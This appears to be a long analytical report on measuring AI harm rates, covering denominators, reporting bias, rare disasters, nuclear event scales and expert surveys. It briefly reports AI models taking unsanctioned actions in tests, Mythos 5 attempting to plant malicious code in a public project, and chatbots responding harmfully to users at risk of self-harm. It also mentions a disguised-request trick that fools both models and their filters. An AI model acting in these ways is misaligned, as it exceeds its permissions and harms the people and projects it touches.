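In 92 of 524 checks (18 per cent), a different attack worked after a defender's repair had stopped the first one. The checks were not independent, so this rate is only a rough guide.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so a useful comparison would have to track both what the attackers' models can do and how quickly and how well likely victims fix their systems.

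## Can incident counts be corrected for use and reporting?

Analysts can correct an incident count for use when someone has recorded how much people use the system, as companies record the miles their self-driving cars travel. They can rarely do this for fraud or cyberattacks, because criminals don't report how often they try. Unreported harm is harder to correct for, and the result is usually a range instead of a single number.

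### The missing denominator

Analysts need a measure of exposure as the denominator to turn an incident count into a harm rate. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers the lack of this denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

Santoro thinks the problem mostly doesn't affect self-driving cars, although California's mileage figures had the gaps described earlier. In most other areas, people haven't agreed what to count. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), the denominator could be the number of files created, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do harm. Nobody keeps a register of any of these. In hiring, an estimated 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the number of hiring decisions that AI influences is unknown.

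In medicine, an incident count could be divided by several different denominators. Suppose a hospital links ten cases of patient harm to AI in one month. Its incident rate could vary widely depending on which denominator it uses.

| Denominator | Number in the month | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every output from the AI, whether or not anyone sees it | 200,000 | 0.005% |
| Every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation | 5,000 | 0.2% |
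| Every patient encounter in which AI was active | 1,000 | 1% |

The first rate makes software look safer if it produces a lot of background output. If a supplier doubled the number of outputs per patient without changing anyone's care, its product would look twice as safe. Hospitals could count the decisions in the second row if their records flagged them, but Santoro says most records don't. Even a good rate would not show that AI caused the harm. Showing that would require comparing these patients with similar patients treated without AI. Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can hide a group that the AI serves badly.

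### A method for comparing two years

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues have analysts choose the denominator before counting incidents. Each analysis starts with a four-part question: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For example, among self-driving cars on US public roads, how many crashes cause injury or property damage per million miles in a calendar year?

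The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers.

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A figure from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | An estimate pieced together from partial sources |
| 3 | A range that experts consider plausible |
| 4 | No estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree |

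Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases mostly provide a floor for the harm estimate.

Dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the change in the harm rate. The result is one of four trajectories.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure growing | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure shrinking | Receding | Concentrating |

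These labels describe direction only. Total harm can grow quickly on a "mitigating" trajectory if exposure grows faster than the rate falls.

Dividing incidents by use works well for self-driving cars. American companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from industry figures that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

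The 2025 mileage is the weakest part of the calculation. The researchers scaled up the total mileage Waymo announced, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using only the lower share and about 7.5 using only the higher one. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds with either estimate.

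### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers' main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how often a chatbot encourages the user, or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes this number, so they built an estimate in four steps:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide and assume that 18 per cent are American.
2. Scale the number up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic.
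3. Assume that 0.15 per cent of users have such a conversation each week. This is OpenAI's figure for users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
4. Multiply by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests, which they put at roughly 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
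| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while exposure tripled, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating. But they calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a test result:

harmful conversations = relevant conversations × share of undesired responses

Dividing the incident counts by the number of relevant conversations gives back the test results. The rate for 2024 is 60 per cent because OpenAI's tests gave that figure, and the rate for 2025 is an average of 60, 20 and 8 per cent, weighted by use. The rates would be the same even if the estimates of use were ten times too high in both years.

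The evidence that chatbots became safer therefore comes from measuring the models directly, not from observed harm. Recorded incidents had almost no influence. Even the AI Incident Database's highest count for 2025, about 110,000, was less than 3 per cent of the estimated total.

The test results may not represent ordinary conversations either. OpenAI tested its models on challenging conversations, so the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. Models can also get worse over long conversations, and many of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages. The researchers had no results for models older than GPT-4o, and they assumed that other companies' chatbots had improved as much as OpenAI's. If the others had not improved and handled 40 per cent of the conversations in 2025, the overall rate would still have fallen, but by much less, to about 44 per cent.

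### What the percentages mean

Mengesha and colleagues also simulated how errors in their estimates could change the classification. They gave each estimate a margin, in the form of an uncertainty factor u:

95% range = estimate / u to estimate × u

The estimates have an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, so the number of harmful conversations in 2025 could range from 2 to 8 million. A program repeatedly draws random values for harm and exposure in both years, then classifies each set of values. If either harm or exposure changes by less than about 5 per cent between the two years, the program counts that set as unclassifiable.

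The published result was 58.6 per cent mitigating, 31.6 per cent unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent escalating. The same inputs imply a chance of more than 80 per cent that the harm rate fell, not 58.6 per cent. About 82.3 per cent of draws are mitigating, 13.5 per cent are escalating, and 4 per cent are too close to flat to classify.

The published figures are lower because of an adjustment for draws that point in opposite directions. In this case, the classifiable share is roughly the difference between the two main results:

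82.3 − 13.5 = 68.8 per cent

The program splits this 68.8 per cent between mitigating and escalating in their original proportions and labels the rest unclassifiable. This presents the result cautiously, but the adjusted figures are no longer ordinary probabilities. For self-driving cars, where the evidence was better, the adjusted figure for mitigating was 91 per cent.

Another problem with the chatbot simulation is that it draws harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high by the same proportion and the rate would not change, but the simulation treats this as an error that could change the rate. It also relies on uncertainty factors that the researchers describe as rough estimates.

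### Why attacks and scams could not be classified

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. To measure exposure, they needed the number of attacks, including those that failed or went unnoticed, but attackers don't report their attempts.

A partial count of incidents can be misleading. In data that the telecoms company Verizon collects from investigators, insurers and police, breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 between two consecutive years, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Breaches made up 87 per cent of the large companies' recorded incidents in the first year and 96 per cent in the second. It is more likely that these companies dealt with failed attacks themselves, so Verizon's contributors never heard about them, than that almost every attack succeeded.

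The records also didn't show which breaches involved AI. The researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers now use it, which may be reasonable but makes it impossible to separate the effect of AI from the growth of cybercrime. They could estimate the number of large financial companies in the world, at 1,500 to 2,500, but that number would stay the same even if criminals attacked each company ten times as often.

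Deepfake investment scams had the same problem. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Complaints could be divided by the number of American adults who use the internet, which is 249 million, but that number hardly changes from year to year. The harm rate would therefore appear to rise whenever scams increased, even if each attempt had become less likely to succeed.

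Security companies report large increases in deepfake fraud, such as a 1,300 per cent rise in attempts against call centres in one year, but these figures cover different kinds of fraud and different periods. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts probably grew faster than losses, which would mean people are getting better at spotting the scams, though they rightly treat this as a guess.

The number of uses is also unknown for some harms other than deliberate misuse. The researchers failed to classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition errors. State and local police conduct most of the searches, and nobody systematically counts them. The latest public data on how many jurisdictions used the technology was from 2020, so any later figure was an extrapolation.

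| Case | Evidence of harm | Evidence of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving crashes | Mandatory reports | Miles, partly estimated | Mitigating |
| Chatbots and self-harm | OpenAI's tests multiplied by exposure | Estimated conversations | Mitigating |
| Wrongful arrests | News reports and court cases | Share of jurisdictions using the technology | Unclassifiable |
| Attacks on financial companies | Reported breaches | No count of attacks | Unclassifiable |
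| Deepfake investment scams | FBI complaints | No reliable count of attempts | Unclassifiable |

### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfake use

When nobody has counted use, researchers can look for something that might rise and fall with it. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham and colleagues tried this with 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Their proxy was the number of stars that eight free deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A star works like a bookmark. Because old tools fall out of use, they halved the weight of each star every 24 months:

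weight = 0.5^(age of star in months / 24)

A statistical model then predicted the number of incidents each month from this index, Google searches for "deepfake", and a trend over time. The researchers measured risk by how far the actual number exceeded the prediction. They found that risk rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months.

Stars are a poor measure of how many deepfakes people make. A programmer can star a tool without using it, and a fraudster can make thousands of videos with one copy. People who use phone apps or paid websites don't appear in the index. Abraham and colleagues got the same two-level pattern when they changed the half-life of a star's weight to 6 or 12 months. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on how fast old stars lose weight, but the test doesn't show that stars track use.

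The proxy greatly affected how the researchers interpreted the data. The database recorded 13.2 incidents a month from February to September 2025, the most in any period they examined, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the programs had gained so many stars. The paper leaves open whether deepfakes had become less dangerous per use or the star count had simply grown faster than the number of incidents.

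The opposite problem appears in the early years. Between July 2020 and September 2021, incidents averaged about 0.3 a month, up slightly from 0.2 before, but the adjusted risk fell by almost one standard deviation. The paper credits a TikTok policy introduced in August 2020 with significantly reducing risk, which is hard to believe when there were only four or five incidents in those 15 months.

The date of the main change is also uncertain. When the researchers let their program divide the data into five periods instead of three, the jump came in January 2023, and most of 2022 looked ordinary. Their measure would miss a smooth rise in harm per use, because the model's time trend would absorb it. The stars may show that deepfake tools became easier to get, but they are too weak a proxy to calculate a harm rate from.

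### An index of incidents and usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance report discussed earlier, combines many proxies. Its incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. Its usage index covers the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. The researchers divided each series by its first value, usually from 2023, before averaging.

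The fall of about 80 per cent in incidents per unit of use comes from dividing the 2025 incident index of 3.77 by the usage index of 19.26. The researchers repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of them. The exception left out the AI Incident Database and lawsuits, so the incident index relied entirely on company disclosures. The researchers attribute that result partly to missing data for 2023.

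These checks show that no single series is responsible for the fall, but its size depends heavily on what analysts compare.

| Measure of incidents | Measure of use | Period | Final ratio (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | 12.1% |
| Combined index | Combined index | 2023–2025 | 19.6% |
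| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | Messages sent to ChatGPT | 2024–2025 | 87.5% |

Only the last row uses two figures from the same company. It shows by far the smallest fall, though over one year instead of two. Business spending is a particularly odd denominator for the first row, because most of the incidents involve consumers.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges biases in its data. The incident index combines actual harm, misuse that companies stopped, and claims that haven't been proved in court. Company disclosures have the detection bias described earlier, and lawsuits depend partly on what lawyers think they can win. Newer models also process much more text for each answer, which makes use appear to have grown faster than it did.

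Leaving out one series at a time can't correct a bias that most of the series share. Growing underreporting may be one such bias. If the share of incidents that people recorded had fallen from 5 per cent to 1 per cent in two years, that would account for the whole decline in the combined ratio. A fall that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain much of the decline.

### Setting limits on unreported harm

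Analysts who don't know the share of harm that people report can still work out what different shares would imply. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends the approach of the economist Charles Manski, which gives a range for the true value instead of a single estimate. If the share reported lies between r_low and r_high, then

recorded number / r_high ≤ true number ≤ recorded number / r_low

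Investment fraud complaints to the FBI are an example. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The underlying surveys date from 2005 to 2017, so the share may have changed.

| Assumed share reported | True number in 2024 | True number in 2025 | Did fraud rise? |
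|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4.8% in both years | 1 million | 1.5 million | Yes |
| 4% to 5% in each year | 960,000 to 1.2 million | 1.5 to 1.8 million | Yes |
| 3% to 10% in each year | 480,000 to 1.6 million | 730,000 to 2.4 million | Can't tell |

In the last row, fraud might have fallen while victims became more willing to complain. A comparison between two counts is safe only if

larger count / smaller count > r_high / r_low

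Recorded complaints rose by a factor of about 1.5. The possible reporting shares differ by a factor of 1.25 in the second row and 3.3 in the third, so a change in reporting could explain the whole rise in the third row but not in the second. Only the second row therefore supports the conclusion that fraud rose. The same test applies to two AI systems. If one has four times as many reported incidents per use as the other, we can conclude that it is more harmful unless its incidents could be at least four times as likely to be reported.

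These limits are only as reliable as the estimated range for the share of incidents that get reported. If that share could be close to zero, the true number has effectively no upper limit. Analysts can narrow the range by surveying victims or by checking a sample of cases from hospitals, courts or company logs against the database.

The second tool, the E-value, deals with hidden differences between the groups or years in a comparison. For a risk ratio RR, which is the higher harm rate divided by the lower one,

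E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The self-driving crash rate in 2024 was about 1.74 times the 2025 rate, which gives an E-value of 2.9. Suppose the cars were no safer in 2025 but drove more on easy roads. For that change to explain the whole improvement, difficult roads would have to be about 2.9 times as common in the 2024 mileage as in the 2025 mileage, and also make a crash about 2.9 times as likely. If one of these figures were lower, the other would have to be higher. Someone who knows where the cars drove can judge whether that is plausible.

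An E-value does not account for unreported harm. If the share of crashes that companies reported had fallen by 43 per cent between the two years, the recorded rate would have fallen just as much with no change in safety. An analyst who saw only the E-value of 2.9 might be too confident in the result. The legal duty to report crashes makes such a fall unlikely for self-driving cars. For most other AI harms, differences in reporting are probably the greater worry.

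### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Dividing incident counts by use makes sense for accidents because something can go wrong with every mile driven or medical decision made. The correction can work if somebody logs the use and most of the harm is reported. Self-driving cars come close to meeting both conditions. Facial recognition could meet the first if police forces had to publish how many searches they run.

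Total use is the wrong denominator for deliberate misuse, because most users don't intend to harm anyone. These invented figures illustrate the problem for a chatbot that some criminals use for fraud.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Attempted frauds | 1 million | 2 million |
| Victims | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Victims per million users | 10 | 10 |
| Victims per million attempts | 1,000 | 1,500 |

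The rate per user is unchanged, although each attempt has become 50 per cent more likely to succeed. If many innocent users joined, the rate per user could even fall while the fraud was getting worse. Only the rate per attempt would show the change, and nobody but the criminals knows how many attempts they made.

Companies can count the misuse they detect, but that number depends on how hard they look, as it did with Amazon's reports of child abuse material. Government agencies may have better records of cyberattacks, since financial companies have to tell them about breaches. Mengesha and colleagues think these records might be enough to classify attacks on large financial companies. The agencies would still need a way to estimate how many attacks failed.

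## What can past harm say about disasters that have not happened?

A record with no disasters limits how likely one can be, but the limit is often too high to be reassuring. If something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. An AI system that has caused no disasters in 1,000 uses could therefore still cause up to about 3,000 in a million uses.

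If each use has a chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of no disaster in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

In the UK institute's tests described earlier, five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. By the rule of three, their combined rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's observed rate was 3 per cent, so the clean record doesn't show that the five were safer than Sol.

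Showing that disasters are very rare takes a very long record. To show that a system causes fewer than one disaster per million uses, it must be used three million times without a disaster. Showing that an aviation system meets the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers can't rely on a clean record alone.

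The rule also assumes that someone would record every disaster and trace it to the AI system. If they would do so for only one in ten, the limit rises to 30/n.

The rule fails altogether when the system, its users or their access to it changes. Suppose a model would succeed in half of all serious attempts at some attack, but none of its first 1,000 vetted users tries one. The rule gives a limit of 0.3 per cent per use. If the company then lets anyone download the model, that limit can't be used to predict what criminals will do with it.

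### When one disaster does most of the damage

Even a good estimate of how often accidents happen may be a poor guide to total harm. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused nearly 60 per cent of all the damage.

Statisticians call such harm heavy-tailed. Wheatley and colleagues found that a Pareto distribution described the recent accidents well:

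P(damage > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest damage the formula covers, and α, which determines how quickly larger accidents become rarer, was about 0.55. Accidents that do ten times as much damage are only about 3.5 times rarer, so a few of the largest account for most of the total damage. When α is below one, the average cost tends to keep rising as more accidents are recorded. With ten times as many on record, it would typically be six or seven times higher. Real losses have a limit, so the average must eventually stop rising, but that may take a long time.

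Suppose one AI incident in 1,000 costs $1 billion and the rest cost $10,000 each. The true average is about $1 million. A database of 200 incidents has an 82 per cent chance of containing none of the expensive ones, in which case its average is $10,000, about a hundred times too low. Existing databases often lack reliable figures for losses, so it is hard to tell from them whether AI harm is this uneven. But one flaw in a widely used model can affect millions of people at once, so a heavy tail seems likely.

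The largest accidents may not fit the pattern of the others. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) puts Fukushima's expected cost at $170 billion and concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", outliers even for a heavy-tailed distribution. If so, extrapolating from smaller accidents would underestimate the largest ones. But there are very few such accidents, so this conclusion is less secure than the finding that losses are very uneven.

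Past harm can still show that predictions were wrong. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the nuclear industry's calculated risks with its actual losses. The calculations had underestimated the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. This comparison drew on decades of accidents, but the most capable AI models have been in use for only months.

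### Near misses and the nuclear event scale

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they seem to offer a way round the shortage of data:

disasters per year = near misses per year × chance that the last safeguard fails

Suppose a type of AI system has 20 near misses in a year and no disasters. By the rule of three, the last safeguard could fail up to 15 per cent of the time (3/20). Multiplying this by 20 near misses a year gives an upper limit of three disasters a year, the same limit the rule gives for one year without a disaster. Counting near misses therefore improves the estimate only if there is separate evidence of how reliable the last safeguard is, such as test results.

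The nuclear industry has a scale that takes the remaining safeguards into account. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. The IAEA's leaflet *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* describes seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents".

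| Level | Event | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Widespread effects on health and the environment |
| 5 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Severe damage to the reactor core |
| 4 | Tokaimura, 1999 | Fatal radiation doses to workers |
| 3 | Vandellòs, 1989 | A fire that knocked out safety systems |
| 2 | Forsmark, 2006 | A shared fault that weakened the emergency power supply |

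Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), raters assess an event's effect on people and the environment, on the barriers that contain radiation, and on "defence in depth", the layers of protection that prevent accidents. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level. The manual explains that most events do no harm, so a scale based only on harm would put nearly all of them at level 0.

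For defence in depth, the rating depends on how bad the accident could have been and how much protection was left. At a shut-down reactor, for example, raters count the independent safety layers that still worked. They can raise the rating by one level if a single cause disabled several protections, or if there were problems with procedures or safety culture.

Damage-based ratings can understate how serious an event was when protective measures worked. A prompt evacuation can keep radiation doses low after a very serious accident, just as a hospital's backups can limit the damage from a cyberattack. INES partly avoids this problem by rating large releases on the amount of radioactive material that escaped instead of the doses people received.

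### What critics object to

Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale for quantification of severe and catastrophic events*, objects that INES is a ranking with no levels above 7, that its purpose was public relations, and that it confuses magnitude with intensity, which seismologists keep separate for earthquakes. Smythe proposed a scale based only on the radioactivity released into the air:

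M = log₁₀(20 × R)

where R is the release in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, adjusted to the equivalent amount of iodine-131. Chernobyl scores 8.0 and Fukushima 7.5, so Chernobyl released about three times as much, although both are level 7 on INES. This scale has gaps of its own. It leaves out radioactivity released into the sea, and it gives a score of zero to a meltdown that the building contains.

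Wheatley and colleagues found that INES levels were inconsistent with both the cost of accidents and the radiation released. Fukushima's level would have to be between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

INES also caps events that only weaken safeguards at level 3, even if a nuclear power plant has no protection left. This separates near misses from accidents, but it means that a near meltdown can get a lower rating than a single death from radiation, which is level 4.

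The IAEA warns against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries, because serious events are rare and countries report minor ones differently. Anyone who ranked AI companies by their near misses would face the same difficulty.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Some safety managers have tried to predict major accidents by counting minor ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. If the ratio were fixed, a company that halved its minor accidents would also halve its major ones, and regulators could estimate the risk of a disaster by counting minor accidents.

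The nuclear record is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio. Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents costing over $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s onwards. The median cost of an accident also fell by a factor of about 3.5. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, so the worst accidents accounted for more of the damage.

Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, expected a smooth progression from small releases to large ones but found a gap. Four accidents had magnitudes of 7.3 or more, and the next largest had 5.2, which means it released less than a hundredth as much radioactivity as any of the four. He suggests that once an accident reaches a certain size, it may run out of control. He puts Three Mile Island, one of the four, at 7.9. That figure is doubtful because it would make the release almost as large as Chernobyl's, but the gap remains if Three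 Mile Island is excluded.

Oil refining provides a similar warning. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas City. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates at its American refineries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of such disasters. Preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions, which have different causes.

A ratio can still be useful when minor and major accidents share a cause. If a self-driving car keeps braking too late, its minor collisions are a warning of worse ones. Those minor collisions would be much less useful for predicting a failure like the one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after a crash. Similarly, thousands of embarrassing chatbot answers are poor evidence of how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon.

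### Grading an AI near miss

An AI scale modelled on INES would record which safeguards failed, which held, and how much harm could have followed if they had all failed. Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project would rate higher on this scale than on one based on damage, because the maintainer who refused the code was one of the last safeguards. To use the rating as evidence of capability, investigators would also have to record how hard each failed safeguard was to defeat.

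Counting layers of safeguards may also work less well for AI. Nuclear engineers try to count only independent layers, but AI safeguards may share a weakness, in which case two offer little more protection than one. For example, a request disguised as security testing might fool both a model and the filter that checks its output. INES also excludes deliberate attacks, which make up a large share of AI incidents. Unlike an equipment failure, a criminal stopped by one safeguard can try another approach.

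Gomez and colleagues include near misses in their criteria for international coordination. A near miss leads to a lower-level alert if it reveals a failure that could affect other systems or countries. Three kinds of event lead to full escalation even if nobody has been harmed: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a developer losing control of its model.

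Gomez and colleagues borrowed this approach from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They think it makes sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the resulting harm. For example, a company might know that its model had helped with a weapon, but not whether anyone had built it. Unlike INES, this system doesn't rank every near miss below an actual death. The drawback is that officials may respond to some events that would never have led to harm.

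### Disasters that would leave no records

Some disasters could not appear in any record because nobody would survive to write it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore makes such disasters look rarer than they are.

Suppose there are 1,000 planets with intelligent life. Half suffer a catastrophe, which wipes out everyone in nine cases out of ten. That leaves 500 planets with no catastrophe and 50 whose inhabitants survived one. Only 9 per cent of the planets with anyone left to study history have a catastrophe in their past, although the true figure is 50 per cent. In general, if P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q the chance that it kills everyone,

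share of surviving planets with a past catastrophe = P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

The closer Q is to one, the less the record reveals.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), rejects the claim that our need to have survived biases the record of past catastrophes in the way ordinary survivorship bias does. One argument against the bias treats survival as part of the evidence. If catastrophes strike half of all planets, the chance of being alive with a clean record is 50 per cent. If they strike only 1 per cent, it is 99 per cent. The clean record therefore favours the lower risk by about two to one, whether the catastrophes kill everyone or no one. If we instead take survival for granted and compare only the surviving planets, the figures become 91 and 99.9 per cent, assuming nine in ten catastrophes kill everyone, and the clean record is almost no evidence for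 the lower risk.

The disagreement is about whether our own survival counts as evidence. It has little bearing on most AI incident records, because even a disaster that killed a million people would leave plenty of others to report it. The short history of capable AI limits what these records can show much more.

### Asking experts

Researchers can also ask experts how likely a disaster is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

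The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, but estimated severity only for those in their own areas. For each of those risks, they divided 100 points among the five severity levels described earlier, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would take additional measures against AI risks, and again assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The five risks with the highest expected severity had these average probabilities of catastrophic harm.

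| Risk | No additional measures (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Without additional measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even with them, every risk had at least a 5 per cent chance.

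These figures are easy to misread. "Catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so Fukushima would qualify on cost alone. The risks also overlap, since an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows. With pragmatic measures, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 12 per cent if the same disaster accounted for all 24 risks, but would be over 70 per cent if the risks were independent. The study did not collect estimates of this combined probability.

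The question was ambiguous. According to the wording MIT FutureTech published, experts had to say how likely "each of the following levels of harm" was to occur. Minor and severe harm can both occur within five years, but the experts' answers had to add up to 100. Some experts may have considered the worst single event and others the total harm.

The intervals also understate the real uncertainty, because they reflect how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts but not any error that most of the experts shared. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but one tournament set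 its threshold at 800 million deaths, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's.

The study is more useful for comparing risks than for deciding whether the chance of a particular catastrophe is 2 or 20 per cent. Even the comparisons need care, because different experts rated different risks, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

### Rating a threat before it does damage

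Astronomers rate the danger of an asteroid before any impact. The Torino scale, which Richard Binzel proposed in 1995, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth with the energy of the impact. On the website Science 2.0, the physicist Tommaso Dorigo suggested a similar scale for AI with three levels of severity.

| Severity | Threat index |
|---|---|
| Limited to particular places or systems | 0 to 4 |
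| Major disruption to society | 4 to 8 |
| Threat to humanity's existence | 9 if the probability is below 0.01 per cent, otherwise 10 |

The index rises with probability in the first two rows, but probability hardly matters in the last. A threat to humanity's existence gets a 10 whether its probability is 0.02 per cent or 90 per cent, so safety measures could make it thousands of times less likely without changing its rating. Dorigo calls his probabilities arbitrary and his severity levels debatable. He offers the scale as a way to start a discussion and says nobody should use it to allocate resources.

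In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger rate risks using six colours, from white to purple. The colour depends on the probability of the disaster over the next 100 years if experts know it, and otherwise on how much prevention the risk requires. Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red, full-scale nuclear war orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

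They argue that the right amount of prevention often doesn't depend much on the exact probability. If a government should take the same precautions against a 2 per cent risk as against a 20 per cent risk, it doesn't have to settle which figure is right. But then the rating can't justify the precautions, because experts have to decide which precautions are necessary before they can choose a colour.

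The Torino scale has a firmer basis than either proposal because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path. They can revise the chance of an impact, often by a large amount, as they track the asteroid for longer. Dorigo has no comparable measurements for AI, and Turchin and Denkenberger have a group of experts weigh whatever information is available.
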